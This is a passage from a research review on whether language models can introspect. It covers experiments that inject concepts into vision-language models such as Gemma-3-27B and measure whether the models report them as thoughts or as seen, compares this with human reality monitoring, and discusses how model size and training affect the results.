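Even a model that passed the three-way test might not be monitoring itself in any rich sense. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very accurate but would still work like any other feature detector. For self-monitoring, they require a state that represents another state *as* a state of the network, and they think showing this will take evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers. Zou and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

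### Seen or injected

A model that processes images can mistake an injected concept for something in the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues tested six models for this mistake in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). In each trial, the model received an image and had to name the main object it saw, say whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought. They injected one of 150 concepts, such as "airplane", while the image was plain grey or showed something else.

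With a grey image, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7% it also named the concept correctly and did not claim to see it. It falsely reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When researchers repeated the injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind, Gemma gave the exact word 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about thoughts. So the injection's tendency to put the word into any answer explains only a small part of the result.

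None of the other five models clearly did better than this kind of baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but gave the exact name for only 3% of them.

Gemma often got the source wrong. At the strength that worked best, where the added vector was 20% as long as the activation, it reported the injected concept as visible in 22.7% of trials. At half that strength it never did, and at double the strength it did so in 51%. The wording of the prompt mattered as much, even though the injection was the same:

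| Prompt | Correct report | Concept reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Without the sentence saying that injected thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
| Asks about the injection before the image | 0% | 17% |
| Introduction adapted from Lindsey's | 0% | 52% |

A low score can result from different failures. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a direction associated with answering "yes" and added it at a later layer. When the prompt asked about the injection first, adding the direction raised correct reports from 0% to 38.7%, so the model had the right concept available but wasn't reporting it. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey's, adding the direction produced many more "yes" answers but only 2.7% correct reports. The model still reported the concept as something it had seen about half the time.

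When the image contained a real object, correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7% and detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. To find out when this interference happens, the researchers replaced the activations for the real image with those for a grey image partway through the network. Replacing them by layer 15 restored correct reports to 33.3%, but replacing them at layer 25 or later did not, by which point information from the image had already reached the tokens that produce the answer.

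With a reworded prompt, Gemma also made the opposite mistake, reporting an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. The supposed thoughts were its own associations with the objects, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. When a thought was injected and the picture showed an unrelated object, the rate was 92%. Because the two rates were practically equal, a report of an injected thought under that prompt was no evidence of an injection.

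The result also depends on where the direction is added. When the researchers added a direction built from pictures at the image's tokens in layer 21, Gemma reported the object as seen in almost half of the trials and almost never as injected. When they added strong random vectors at the same tokens, it reported an injection in up to 46% of trials but did not report seeing any particular object. The model seems to detect meaningless disturbances at these tokens but to treat a coherent object as part of the picture.

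The same interventions affect ordinary descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs while they injected a representation of an object absent from each one. Gemma mentioned the object in 87% of captions when they injected at the image tokens, and in none without an injection. When they asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated injections had a similar effect. A developer who checked for such errors only with direct questions would miss most of them. The experiment doesn't show how many of the objects that models invent in normal use have this cause.

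### How people tell imagination from perception

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to distinguish perceived content from internally generated content. In an influential 1981 account, concerned mainly with memory, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them.

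Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, scanned people's brains while they looked for a faint pattern in visual noise and imagined either the same pattern or a different one. When people vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to report that it was really there, even if the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region, predicted these reports whether or not the pattern was present. The brain seems to combine imagined and perceived signals and to treat the result as real if it is strong enough.

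Gemma's mistakes partly fit such a rule, because it more often "saw" what was injected when the injection was stronger. But strength can't be the only factor, since deleting one sentence from the prompt nearly tripled the rate of these mistakes without changing the injection.

People also usually know when they are trying to imagine something, a clue that an injection does not give a network. Injection is more like the electrical stimulation that gave patients an illusion of motion. Like the network, the patients did nothing to produce the experience, and they could not have told from its content alone that an electrode caused it.

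### The age and size of the models tested

Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% success rate comes from models that are now more than a year old. Most of the open models in the other studies have 4 to 72 billion parameters, and many are even older. These results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can't do.

These results also do not support a simple prediction of success from model size. The two most capable Claude models did best, but among the others, success did not closely follow capability. Llama 3.1 405B detected fewer injections than the smaller Qwen3-235B. In the study with images, Gemma-3-27B clearly beat the larger Qwen3.5-35B, although the Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

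Training seems to matter at least as much. Rivera and Africa, cited by Macar and colleagues, trained models specifically to notice steering. Detection reached 95.5% and correct naming reached 71.2%, with no false alarms. A newer model could therefore detect far more than 20% of injections without being much larger.

Becoming more sensitive to unusual states wouldn't necessarily help a model identify their source, because it might also flag more states caused by obsessive prompts. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to distinguish these from states caused by outside intervention, and their prompt-only trials can be used to measure whether it has.
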